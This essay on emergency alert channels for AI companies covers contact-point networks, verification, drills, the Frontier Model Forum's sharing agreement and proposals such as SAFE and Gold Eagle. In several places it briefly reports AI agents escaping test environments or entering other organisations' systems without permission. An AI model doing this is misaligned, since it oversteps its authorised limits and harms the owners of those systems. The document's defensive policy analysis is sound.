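AI companies face much the same choice. At night the security team is awake and understands the logs, but the legal team and senior managers, who have the authority, are asleep. A company can copy Norway by writing down in advance what the security desk may do alone, such as saving records and isolating a machine for four hours. It should also keep the desk specialised. According to the Council of Europe's summary of a meeting of the network, the British representative warned that using a single department for every kind of international request may dilute its staff's skills. The problem would be worse at a general customer-service desk that also takes theft alerts.

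### How fast the contacts answer

Twice a year the Convention's secretariat runs a "ping test", in which it sends every contact point a message and records how long each takes to reply. The table combines results from the Council of Europe's 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points*. By the end of each test, 68 countries had answered.

| Countries that had answered within | 7 June 2023 | 19 February 2024 |
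|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 32 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 38 |
| 12 hours | 59 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 61 | 62 |
| 48 hours | 65 | 68 |
| 6 days | 68 | 68 |

In the 2023 test the last answer took more than three days, but in 2024 all countries had answered within 30 hours. Fast answers did not become more common. Only 35% of countries answered within 15 minutes in each test, and the share that answered within an hour fell from 62% to 56%.

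In the Sunday case, detection, the decision, verification and the freeze took a total of 16 hours, and the thief needed 24 hours to move the copy, so the hosting company had eight hours to pick up the alert. Between 38 and 60 of the 68 countries would have picked it up in that time in 2024. Following the trail through several countries is harder. If each of three countries has a 56% chance of answering within an hour of being asked, the chance that all three do is about 17%.

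These figures may overstate how reliable the network is. The two tests fell on a Wednesday and a Monday, so they don't show what happens on a Sunday night. A reply also proves only that somebody read the message, not that this person could have got a server's data preserved. The secretariat concluded in 2023 that not all contact points were "equally active".

The 2024 exercise also showed how quickly contact details go out of date. The secretariat used it to circulate new details for Sweden, Lithuania, Poland and Ghana, and six more countries reported changes while it was running. Ten of the 68 entries therefore needed updating, even though the secretariat already revises the directory several times a year. A developer's two-year-old list of emergency numbers will probably include some that no longer work.

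The process slows down after the first answer. The 2014 assessment, based on replies from 36 member countries and three observers, found that formal requests typically took six to 24 months. Many were abandoned, along with the investigations that needed them. Only about half of the contact points could send or receive formal requests, and some never learned whether anyone had followed up on the data they had preserved. The assessment described their role in legal assistance as "too limited" and recommended that countries systematically confirm receipt of requests. Ten years later, the moderator of the network's annual meeting asked members to acknowledge requests promptly, which suggests that some still didn't.

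Lack of awareness is also a problem. In a 2023 survey that Eurojust cites, a third of EU police officers said their department had used the network to request disclosure or preservation of data, and 40% did not know whether it had. Similarly, a hosting company's emergency desk can't help the engineer in the Sunday case if she has never heard of it.

Governments have tried to reduce the delay with a second protocol to the Convention, which opened for signature in May 2022. In an emergency, it lets a contact point ask its counterpart for immediate help in getting stored data from a service provider, without a formal request. By October 2024, 47 countries had signed it. The protocol gives the person who answers more power to act, which is the right change because most contact points already answer within a day.

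### A hotline without a treaty

The engineers who run the internet's large networks built their own hotline, INOC-DBA, without a law requiring it. In NANOG's *Re* (2006), an exchange on the mailing list of North American network operators, one engineer complained that a qualified caller reporting a real fault had no recognised way to get past the front desk. Companies could not let such calls through without also letting in cranks. Another engineer suggested INOC-DBA.

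INOC-DBA stands for "Inter-NOC Dial-By-ASN". A NOC is a network operations centre, where a company monitors its network, and an ASN is the number that identifies each large network on the internet. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit organisation, has run the system over internet telephones since 2002. Its *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A* explains that a caller dials the other network's ASN, and all the phones in that organisation's group ring at once. People cannot call in from the ordinary telephone system. Upadhaya's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System* adds that standard extensions lead to roles such as routing, abuse or incident response, so callers don't need to know who is on duty, and the extensions still work after an employee leaves.

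The design is good because it bypasses the receptionist, has deputies built in, and needs no committee to decide who may join, since anyone who holds a network number qualifies. Todd (2015), in *Re*, a message from Packet Clearing House to the same mailing list, argued that this gave operators a quick way to reach someone with the authority to fix a problem. He was replying to Bob Evans, a chief technology officer who had owned one of the phones about ten years earlier. Evans wrote that his phone never rang and that nobody answered the few times he needed to call someone. After a while he ignored his own phone too.

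This account rests on Evans's memory alone, and Todd said that the hotline was more widely used in Latin America. But nothing in the arrangement would have prevented what Evans describes, as members paid no fees and received no guarantee of service. The hotline also depended on occasional grants. By 2015 Packet Clearing House had moved its staff to a new version of the software and could not add users to the old one. WordDisk's *INOC-DBA*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that Brazil's national computer emergency team took over the secretariat that year.

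The Budapest network obliges its members to take part, has a permanent secretariat and is tested regularly. Its contacts do answer, though often slowly. The hotline had a better telephone link. A network for AI alerts could combine a good link with similar obligations, without a treaty, if its members signed a contract that required them to answer and to take part in tests.

### A proposal for AI companies

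Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has proposed something closer to the police model. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that every provider of a frontier AI system and a government agency each designate contacts for incidents. The company would call a phone line that the agency staffs around the clock, or send a set form to an e-mail address that somebody monitors at all hours. The form would ask what events led to the incident, what its effects were, and what the company has done so far. The company would have to give notice immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident.

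Ortega took the model from industries where an accident could kill thousands. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps an emergency phone line. Operators of American nuclear plants must notify the commission within one to 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is, and then keep reporting on whether their protective measures are working. Laboratories have 24 hours to report an organism that escapes containment, and airlines must report an accident immediately.

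The agency would also coordinate containment. *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the proposal, gives the example of a developer that finds someone using its system to help make a bioweapon. The agency would then bring together specialists in AI security, bioweapons and pandemics. In Ortega's precedents, the speed of response varied widely. On 11 September 2001, the aviation authority closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours later.

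The named contacts and the staffed phone line are sensible, and a company could set up its half tomorrow. But the 24-hour limit is too generous for weight theft. In the Sunday case, the engineer noticed the transfer six hours after it began, so a notice sent at the deadline would arrive 30 hours into the theft, six hours after the thief had moved the copy. Ortega chose the limit as a compromise, because a company may need time to consult experts. The nuclear rules are better because they set a one-hour deadline for the most serious events and longer deadlines for the rest.

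The proposal covers only AI systems that a company has released to the public, so it might not cover the theft of an unreleased model or an agent's escape from a test environment. The company also calls only the agency, so hosting companies and other developers depend on the agency to pass the message on.

Some companies already keep emergency desks, mostly for the police. At the network's 2024 meeting, Google, which is also a frontier developer, said that officers can send preservation requests through a dedicated online system or by email, and that its website has a form for emergency disclosure of user data. TikTok said that it keeps an emergency team on duty at all hours for imminent threats and a separate team for ordinary requests. These desks handle requests for user data, but an engineer at a hosting company who finds what looks like another firm's stolen weights needs a number that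 reaches that firm's security staff. Developers should therefore publish a contact for outsiders as well as keep a private list for one another.

### Direct links or a hub

A network of n members needs n(n − 1)/2 links if every member can call every other directly, but only n if they all go through a hub. Six firms, the number in the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, would need 15 direct links or 6 links to a hub. Thirty firms would need 435 direct links or 30 to a hub.

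A link takes work to maintain, because each side needs the other's current phone numbers, a way to check identity and an occasional test. With two tests a year on each link, six firms would run 30 tests if every pair had a direct link or 12 if they went through a hub, and either is manageable. Thirty firms would need 870 tests with direct links or 60 through a hub, and they would let most of the 870 lapse.

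Whether direct calls or a hub is faster depends on how many people have to hear the alert and how many staff the hub has on shift. Suppose a call with an identity check takes ten minutes. The developer in the Sunday case can reach the hosting company in ten minutes directly, or in 20 through a hub, which has to take the call and then make another. If the same duty officer wants to warn five other developers, calling them herself takes 50 minutes. A hub with five people on shift could do it in 20, including her call to the hub, but a hub with only one person would take an hour.

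The hub is also a single point of failure. If it is reachable 95% of the time, 5% of alerts reach nobody. With direct links to five peers, if each has a 10% chance of not answering and their failures are independent, the chance that nobody answers is 1 in 100,000. A hub also collects every member's incident reports in one place, which makes it attractive to the same intruders.

The Budapest network avoids most of this by keeping only the directory at the centre. Each of its 81 members reports its own changes to the secretariat and receives everyone else's, so no country has to maintain 80 separate lists. Requests go straight from one contact to another. Members can keep a copy of the directory on paper, so they can still call each other if the centre fails. This arrangement suits urgent alerts between AI companies, hosting companies and agencies. The centre can receive a copy of each alert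 and look for patterns across companies, as long as nobody has to wait for it.

### The chance of reaching everyone

Suppose that a developer wants to warn five peers, and each has one contact who answers in time with probability 0.9. If the contacts fail independently, the chance that all five answer is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Each contact looks reliable, yet the whole group hears the alert only 59% of the time. Now give each peer a second contact who also answers with probability 0.9. A peer misses the alert only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of reaching all five becomes

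(1 − 0.1²)⁵ = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Single contacts would each have to answer 99% of the time to get the same result, which is much harder than finding a deputy.

When contacts are less reliable, the network is still unlikely to reach everyone even if each contact has a deputy. If each contact answers within an hour with probability 0.56, the share that did so in the 2024 ping test, the chance of reaching all five in that time is about 5%. Adding a second, equally reliable contact for each raises it to 34%. Yet in November 2025 only 13 of the 81 countries in the Budapest network had more than one contact point. Many of the others presumably have several officers behind the same number, as the Council of Europe recommends, but if that number fails, none of them can be reached through it.

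The sum assumes that the two contacts fail independently, which is often false. Both phones may use the same mobile network, or both people may live in the same time zone and be at the same office party. The directory may have the wrong area code for both. An intruder who has taken over the company's login system can lock out the whole security team at once. Attackers can also choose to act on a public holiday, when every contact in the country is harder to reach.

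A deputy helps less when the same cause can make both contacts unreachable. Suppose that each contact is still unreachable 10% of the time, but half of this comes from a cause that affects both. The pair then fails with a probability of about 0.053 instead of 0.01, and the chance of reaching all five peers drops from 95% to 76%. If every failure had a shared cause, that chance would be 59%, the same as without deputies. A good deputy therefore has as little in common with the first contact as possible. They live in another city or time zone, use another phone company, and have an account that doesn't depend on the company's own login system. For a small firm, the deputy could be an outside incident-response company with written authority to act.

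Not every alert needs to reach all five peers. A warning about an intruder's network address is still much more useful if it reaches four of them than if it reaches none, and the chance that at least four answer is already 92% with a single contact at each. The freeze in the Sunday case depends on only one company, so the money is best spent on making sure that company answers.

### Proving who is calling

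A contact point that acts on every caller's request is dangerous, because a fraudster could pose as an AI company to get a rival's server frozen or to find out what a hosting company knows about a customer. Fear of such calls also slows the response to genuine ones.

The systems already described check identity in advance. INOC-DBA admits only calls from inside its closed network and identifies each organisation by a network number. At the 2024 meeting of the police network, the company Kodex presented a portal that officers use to send data requests to companies. Kodex checks each police agency at sign-up, partly because criminals take over police e-mail accounts to send false requests. Ghana's representative said that registration had taken a few months. A developer that needs help at 3 a.m. can't wait for such a process, so it has to register well in advance with the hosting companies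 and agencies it may need.

The simplest check is a call-back. The recipient hangs up, rings the sender's number from its own copy of the directory, and asks whoever answers whether they sent the alert. The recipient must never use a number the caller supplies. This takes a couple of minutes and also protects against cloned voices. Software can now imitate a person from a short recording, so a familiar voice proves very little, but an impostor can't answer a call to the real company unless he has taken over its phone system. The check also fails if the directory is out of date.

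Cryptographic keys exchanged beforehand work faster. Each organisation creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to the other members, ideally in person. The sender signs an alert with the private key, and the recipient's software checks the signature with the public key within a second. A valid signature shows that whoever sent the alert held the private key and nobody has altered the text since. An intruder who controls the server where the private key is stored can sign messages too, so the company should keep the key on a separate device held by the duty officer.

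The duty officer needs a phone and an account that don't run through the company's own network, because an intruder who can copy weights may also be able to read the company's e-mail and internal chat. If the security team discusses the alert there, the intruder could learn that he has been found and speed up. INOC-DBA only partly met this need. Its phones used the internet connections that its members might be calling about, although Todd noted that an operator could divert calls to ordinary phone lines after hours.

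Recipients should decide how strictly to check an alert based on the action requested. A recipient can start searching its own logs before it has checked anything, but a freeze needs a valid signature or a call-back first. Messages that cancel an alert deserve the most suspicion. A thief can get his server back by persuading the hosting company that the alert was a false alarm, and a tired duty officer at 5 a.m. will be inclined to believe him.

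### Drills

Bob Evans stopped paying attention to a phone that never rang. An AI emergency line would be quiet too, especially for a hosting company that might receive one real alert in several years. Packet Clearing House allowed social calls on its hotline, which also showed people whether their phones worked. The police contacts get practice by handling ordinary crime, but a line for rare events has to get it from drills.

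Testing a contact twice a year reveals little, because one that answers only half the time has a 25% chance of passing both tests. With monthly tests, that contact's chance of passing all twelve in a year is about 1 in 4,000, whereas a contact that answers 99% of the time has an 89% chance. Monthly tests would therefore expose such an unreliable contact within a year, but they would take much longer to distinguish a contact that answers 90% of the time from one that answers 99%.

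The drills should come without warning and outside working hours, including Sunday night in the recipient's time zone. They should also test whether the recipient can act as well as reply. For example, a hosting company could set up a dummy customer with a server, and the drill would ask the duty officer to freeze it. The organisers would record when somebody answered, when that person had verified the sender, and when the server stopped. These times correspond to t(reach), t(verify) and t(act), so members could use measured figures in the time test instead of guesses. If the officer answers in four minutes but then spends three hours looking for a manager, the delay comes from the officer's lack of authority to act alone, and a second phone won't shorten it.

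Some drills should test whether the recipient refuses a fake alert, such as a message with an invalid signature or a call in the cloned voice of a colleague who has agreed to it. Somebody senior at each organisation has to know about the drill and be able to stop it if a real alert arrives.

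## Voluntary channels between AI companies

An AI company may not want its duty officer to warn a competitor, even if a directory and a tested phone line let her call at any hour. A warning about stolen weights reveals to rivals that the company's security failed. A warning about misuse gives them knowledge that the company spent money to acquire, and they may offer nothing in return. Six companies have nevertheless agreed to share some of what they know through the Frontier Model Forum, and several other groups are trying to build wider channels.

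### What the Forum's members agreed

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing safety information, and all its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025. For much of those 20 months, its staff worked with the members' specialists and lawyers on what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum limited the sharing to its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI).

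The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a frontier model without permission or to manipulate it. Members can share suspected attackers, their methods and indicators.
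- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

A weight theft fits the second category, at least partly. The engineer in the Sunday case could send the other members the suspicious network address, because it is an indicator. The published definition doesn't mention the fact of a theft or the name of the stolen model, but the other members can search their own networks without knowing either.

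Misuse is harder to fit into the three categories. The definition of a threat concerns attacks on a model, but someone who uses a model to break into a water company is attacking the company. If he needed a jailbreak, the developer can share it as a vulnerability, but if the model answered him without one, none of the categories clearly covers his account details. The Forum may interpret its rules more broadly, since it has also arranged briefings for researchers at other member firms on OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe malicious users.

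An unauthorised action by an AI agent could count as a capability of concern, because that category includes model autonomy. But the person or organisation that most needs the alert is the owner of the system the agent entered, who will usually not be a member.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, researching safety, writing internal guidance, monitoring for misuse or unauthorised access, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. For example, if Google learns of a jailbreak that works on Anthropic's Claude, it may test its own models against the jailbreak and train them to resist it, but the permitted uses do not include telling customers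 that Claude is easy to break.

The list doesn't include freezing a customer's server either. The entry for incident response covers procedures and countermeasures that a company identifies "in advance", so it is about planning. The entries for threat detection and monitoring would let Microsoft search its systems for an intruder whom OpenAI has reported, but they don't clearly let Microsoft's cloud business cut off the customer it finds. The full contract may settle this. If it doesn't, the members should settle it before an incident occurs.

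The Frontier Model Forum has built legal and technical systems for the exchange, which it says keep the information confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not published their design, and it describes what members have shared only in general terms. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its February 2026 update, gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but outsiders cannot check this.

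These are useful things to exchange, and nearly all of them would be just as useful a week later. The Frontier Model Forum has described information sharing as it defines the term, but the facts that matter for an alert channel are missing from the public record. Its standing page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three updates between March 2025 and May 2026. None of them gives the number of messages, the time they took to arrive, or the penalty for withholding or misusing information, and none mentions a desk staffed at all hours. The Forum may have all of these things, but outsiders cannot quantify t(reach) for its members.

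### Sharing about copycat models

The best-known use of the agreement became public in April 2026. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

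Pooling information can help companies detect copying that each would miss alone. Suppose that each of three companies investigates any group of linked accounts that sends more than 100,000 requests a day. Someone copying their models could send 60,000 requests a day to each company, and so collect 180,000 answers a day, without exceeding any company's limit. If the companies compare the network addresses and sign-up patterns of large users, they can see that the three groups of accounts are linked. They can then look for whoever is behind them and close all the accounts on the same day, so that the copier can't move requests from one company to the next.

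The companies have both a commercial and a safety reason to do this. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person familiar with their findings. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House committee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, so anyone can misuse the copy once its maker releases it openly. Meserole is the Forum's executive director and speaks for an industry that loses money to distillation, but his technical point is correct. It is less clear whether distillation explains much of China's progress, because the three companies had not published evidence on that by April.

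Distillation is an easy test of an alert channel. Collecting enough answers to train a model takes a great many requests, so a warning is still useful if it arrives a few days late. The company sending the warning is a victim and has little to be embarrassed about. All three companies also face the same competitors, who are outside the group. Even so, the people familiar with the matter described the sharing as limited, because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. If lawyers hesitate over a danger that hurts every member equally and leaves them weeks to decide, they will probably hesitate longer over an urgent weekend warning about a theft at a single company.

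### Who is outside

xAI and Nvidia, two American companies with large AI programmes, are not among the Forum's six members. Both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and regular meetings on safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The meetings could lead the companies to exchange phone numbers, but the accord's four layers of controls don't include a duty to warn other companies.

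Chinese developers are also outside the Forum. Anthropic has publicly accused three of them, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities, so the Forum's members are unlikely to invite them in. When an American developer closes a hacker's account, the hacker can switch to a Chinese model whose developer will not have received the warning. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, and if the hacker runs his own copy, the developer could not act on a warning anyway.

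Most hosting companies are also outside the Forum, and a thief who knows which hosts are members will rent a server from one that isn't. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members and sell cloud computing, so an alert reaches three of the largest hosts if their AI safety staff pass it to the people who run the cloud.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the same flaw often works on several models, but reporting it to one developer does nothing to speed a report to another. Independent researchers therefore have to file the same report with every affected company. The initiative has built a shared reporting tool to deal with this.

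In February 2026 the Forum announced a trial of sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on the expansion. Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch an organisation for AI safety standards by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body wouldn't carry alerts itself, but it could make a staffed contact point one of its standards.

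### The other channels

Besides the Forum, an AI company in the United States has four channels to consider, two in operation and two still planned.

| Channel | State | Who may take part | Urgent alerts or slower lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Operating since March 2025 | Six member firms; a trial with others is planned | Slower lessons, as far as is public; its rules also allow indicators |
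| AI-ISAC | Planned, with no launch date in February 2026 | Probably AI companies, agencies and infrastructure operators | Intended to carry quick warnings |
| CISA playbook | Published in January 2025 | Partners in CISA's cyber defence programme | Incidents and flaws, for CISA to act on |
| Gold Eagle, the US coordination group | Operating since summer 2026 | Anyone may report a flaw; the list of participating companies is not public | Software flaws, some of them urgent |
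| SAFE | Draft, open for comment in August 2026 | Developers, users of AI, cloud providers, researchers and others | Slower lessons; urgent notices go straight to the victim |

The proposed AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) comes closest to what a developer needs. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for it, partly to help companies share information about distillation. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, companies would probably use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, so that agencies could quickly warn businesses. Six months after the plan, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters that a draft memo was still moving through the government and that there was no timeline. He wanted to avoid setting up something too similar to what companies already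 had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the response to the Action Plan from the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis centre (IT-ISAC), argues against creating a separate ISAC for AI. It describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and compares it to phishing, which has no ISAC of its own. According to the response, the existing centres know their industries, exchange information with one another and already discuss attacks that involve AI. They also have trusted procedures for receiving sensitive intelligence from the government, so agencies can already tell them about AI-driven threats.

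The IT-ISAC would lose influence to a new centre, but it is largely right about attacks on ordinary companies. A hospital needs to know that a new kind of malware is spreading, and it hardly matters whether a person or a model wrote it. The health care industry's ISAC already has the hospital's contact details, which a new body would need years to collect. The argument is weaker for dangers that begin inside an AI developer. A developer can see who is using a model that it runs itself and shut off their access, which nobody can do for phishing. Hospitals also can't help a developer find its stolen weights. This points to a small group for developers and hosting companies, with an agreed way to pass warnings to the existing ISACs. Meserole, who also has an existing channel of his own to defend, gave Congress similar advice, that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating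 institutions from scratch.

CISA's playbook is a set of instructions for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's programme for working with companies and foreign governments. Companies that aren't partners can apply by e-mail. CISA urges partners to build the playbook into their own incident-response procedures, which is good advice, because engineers won't read a new document during an incident.

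An alert sent this way reaches other companies only through CISA, so its value depends on the agency's staff and influence. In February 2026 the agency was trying to rebuild its depleted staff, and by November it was missing from the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. A developer that relies on CISA to spread a warning should also have the hosting company's number.

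The White House announced the coordination group, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly, and officials would not name the companies taking part, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. Advanced models now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and Gold Eagle is meant to prevent the time that several organisations may waste on the same flaw. A finder reports a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's online platform. Gold Eagle then helps to check the report and remove duplicates, and a valid report opens a case with CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first.

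This is worthwhile, and it resembles the 2024 proposal for warning defenders about dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them. But it deals with software flaws found by AI, and has no obvious way to handle reports of a stolen model or a malicious customer. VINCE also publishes reported flaws and suggested repairs, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. That helps people who need to update their software, but in the Sunday case, a public notice would reveal to the thief which server the investigators were watching.

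The newest proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), covers incidents involving AI agents. It is a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would report any incident in which an AI system enters somebody else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions and a record of what it did. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to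 report an incident even if its agent had misidentified the target as a simulation.

Under the draft, a member tells the affected organisation as soon as possible and sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, the member publishes a preliminary account within 30 days, and it reports on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. In the Sunday case, the report to SAFE would be due on Thursday, four days after the thief moved the copy. The draft might not require a report at all, because it covers what AI systems do and the thief may be a person.

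SAFE is mainly a way to learn from failures, and its organisers present it that way, modelling it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, security specialist Jacob Krell argues that agents need such a system because their failures often leave no flaw to patch and no signature to match. He expects most of the value to come from near misses, which nobody currently publishes. His argument is plausible, but it also means an alert about an agent will often have to describe a pattern of behaviour, which takes longer to write and check than a network address.

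The draft rightly sends the urgent notice directly to the victim instead of through the exchange. But "as soon as possible" is too vague, and OpenAI could have claimed that even its late notice in the Australian case met that standard. The 72-hour limit wouldn't have helped if it protects only customers, because the portal's owner wasn't one. The draft should also set a deadline for notifying non-customers. The alliance needs to include more of the companies whose agents cause such incidents, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a member when it published the draft. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

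### Making trust workable

The Forum's channel has six members and the alliance behind SAFE has more than 120 organisations. The size of a group affects how freely its members can speak. Suppose that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking any given alert, through carelessness or a break-in, and that leaks are independent. The chance that an alert to k recipients leaks is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance that the thief can read an alert is about 5% with five recipients and about 70% with 119, so a sender alerting the larger group has to assume that the thief will read the message. A large group can still exchange lessons after an incident, because the attacker has usually gone by then.

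Small groups also make reciprocity easier to enforce. If one of six companies has contributed nothing in two years, the other five will notice, but in a group of 120 a company's failure to contribute can go unnoticed for much longer.

A company can keep an alert within a small group even when the channel is large, by labelling it. Security teams generally use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains. The sender marks each message with a colour that tells recipients how far they may pass it on:

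| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who receive it |
| AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

For the theft alert in the Sunday case, AMBER+STRICT is a better label than RED, which a nervous sender will be tempted to use for everything. Under RED, the duty officer at the hosting company would need the sender's permission to show the alert to the technician who has to freeze the server. With AMBER+STRICT, the sender can add that only security and legal staff should see it. Different parts of a message can also carry different labels. In the misuse alert, the account details could be AMBER+STRICT while the fingerprint of the attack program is GREEN, so that firms protecting water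 systems can search for it.

The labels are a convention, so compliance depends on recipients wanting to keep receiving alerts, or on a contract that makes the labels binding. The labels also govern only who sees the information. The Forum's list of permitted uses covers what recipients do with it, which is harder to police. If a company learns that a rival's model has suddenly become good at finding software flaws, its researchers know that such progress is possible, and nobody can stop them from considering it when they plan their next model. Alerts about capabilities therefore reveal more than alerts about intruders, and companies have a better reason to hesitate before sending them.

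Another way to protect the sender is to remove its name. This works well for sharing lessons. If a report to SAFE describes how an agent escaped from a test environment, other companies can fix the same weakness without knowing where it happened. It works less well for an urgent alert, because the recipient can't call back to check the message or ask a question. The sender is also easy to guess in a group of six. Each recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates, and a detail about the affected system may identify one of them.

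A hub can avoid part of this problem. The victim gives its name to the hub, which verifies it and passes on only the indicators, with a note that the sender has been verified. Recipients send any questions back through the hub. The extra step makes this a poor way to get a server frozen, but the method is suitable for warning rivals, who only have to search their logs.

### Why a company would warn its rivals

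The sender of an alert takes most of the risk. It may lose customers, its share price may drop, and lawyers may use the message against it. The recipients, who compete with the sender for the same customers, get most of the benefit. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would be a legal promise that good-faith reporting won't be held against the company. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people want to share. He was speaking for one of the organisers a week after the draft appeared, before anyone had needed to report anything.

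A company's incentive to send an alert depends on who receives it. A company whose stolen weights are on a hosting company's server has a strong incentive to call the host, because a freeze may save its most valuable asset. It gains much less from telling other developers that the same intruder may be in their networks. If the company's own AI agent has broken into someone else's system, alerting the system's owner may also lead to a lawsuit.

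The usual reply is that companies deal with one another repeatedly. A company that warns others today will want their warnings next year, and it will lose them if the others find out that it stays silent. Let c be the cost of sending an alert, V the value of all future membership in the group, and d the chance that the others find out about an event the company has hidden. If they do, the company suffers the embarrassment anyway and also loses its place in the group. Sending pays when

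c < d(c + V)

In a hypothetical example, six companies each have one event a year worth sharing. An alert costs the sender $0.5 million and saves each of the other five $1 million. Each member therefore receives $5 million of help a year and spends $0.5 million, a net gain of $4.5 million. If each year counts for 80% as much as the year before, all future years together are worth four times that gain, so V is $18 million. Sharing an ordinary alert, such as one about a new jailbreak, is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught withholding it is above about 3%.

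If admitting a weight theft would cost a company $100 million in lost contracts and lawsuits, sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above about 85%. The future value of membership is the same as before, but it is now small compared with that cost. Reciprocity can therefore produce a steady flow of useful minor warnings and still fail when a theft occurs, so the Forum's record of shared jailbreaks is weak evidence of what its members would do in that case.

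The chance of discovery also depends on the thief. If a criminal posts the weights online, the theft becomes public anyway, so the company has little reason not to disclose it first. A government may keep its copy secret indefinitely, in which case the company can expect its silence to go unnoticed. By this reasoning, rivals are least likely to hear about theft by well-funded states, which is also the kind that current defences are least able to stop.

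An AI agent's actions leave traces in the victim's own logs, so a developer that stays silent about an incident is more likely to be found out. This may be why Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models had reached beyond test environments. Other explanations are possible, including conscience and the knowledge that journalists were already asking.

A common enemy helps because it lowers c and raises the value of each warning. Google's reputation does not suffer when a Chinese competitor copies its model's answers. The effect is weaker when the attacker has a grudge against only one company, or when rivals would gain the customers the victim loses. Repeated dealings also give a company less reason to share warnings when it cares less about the future, perhaps because it is running out of money or expects to pull far ahead of the others. If each year counts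 for only half as much as the one before, V in the example falls from $18 million to $4.5 million, and admitting the theft pays only if the chance of discovery exceeds 96%.

The group could impose a larger penalty on companies that hide a theft. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a company in the original example would admit the theft only if being caught hiding it cost at least another $82 million. A contract could impose such a penalty, and the best time to sign it is before any theft, when each company expects to receive five warnings for every one it sends. But few boards would accept a liability of that size in a voluntary agreement.

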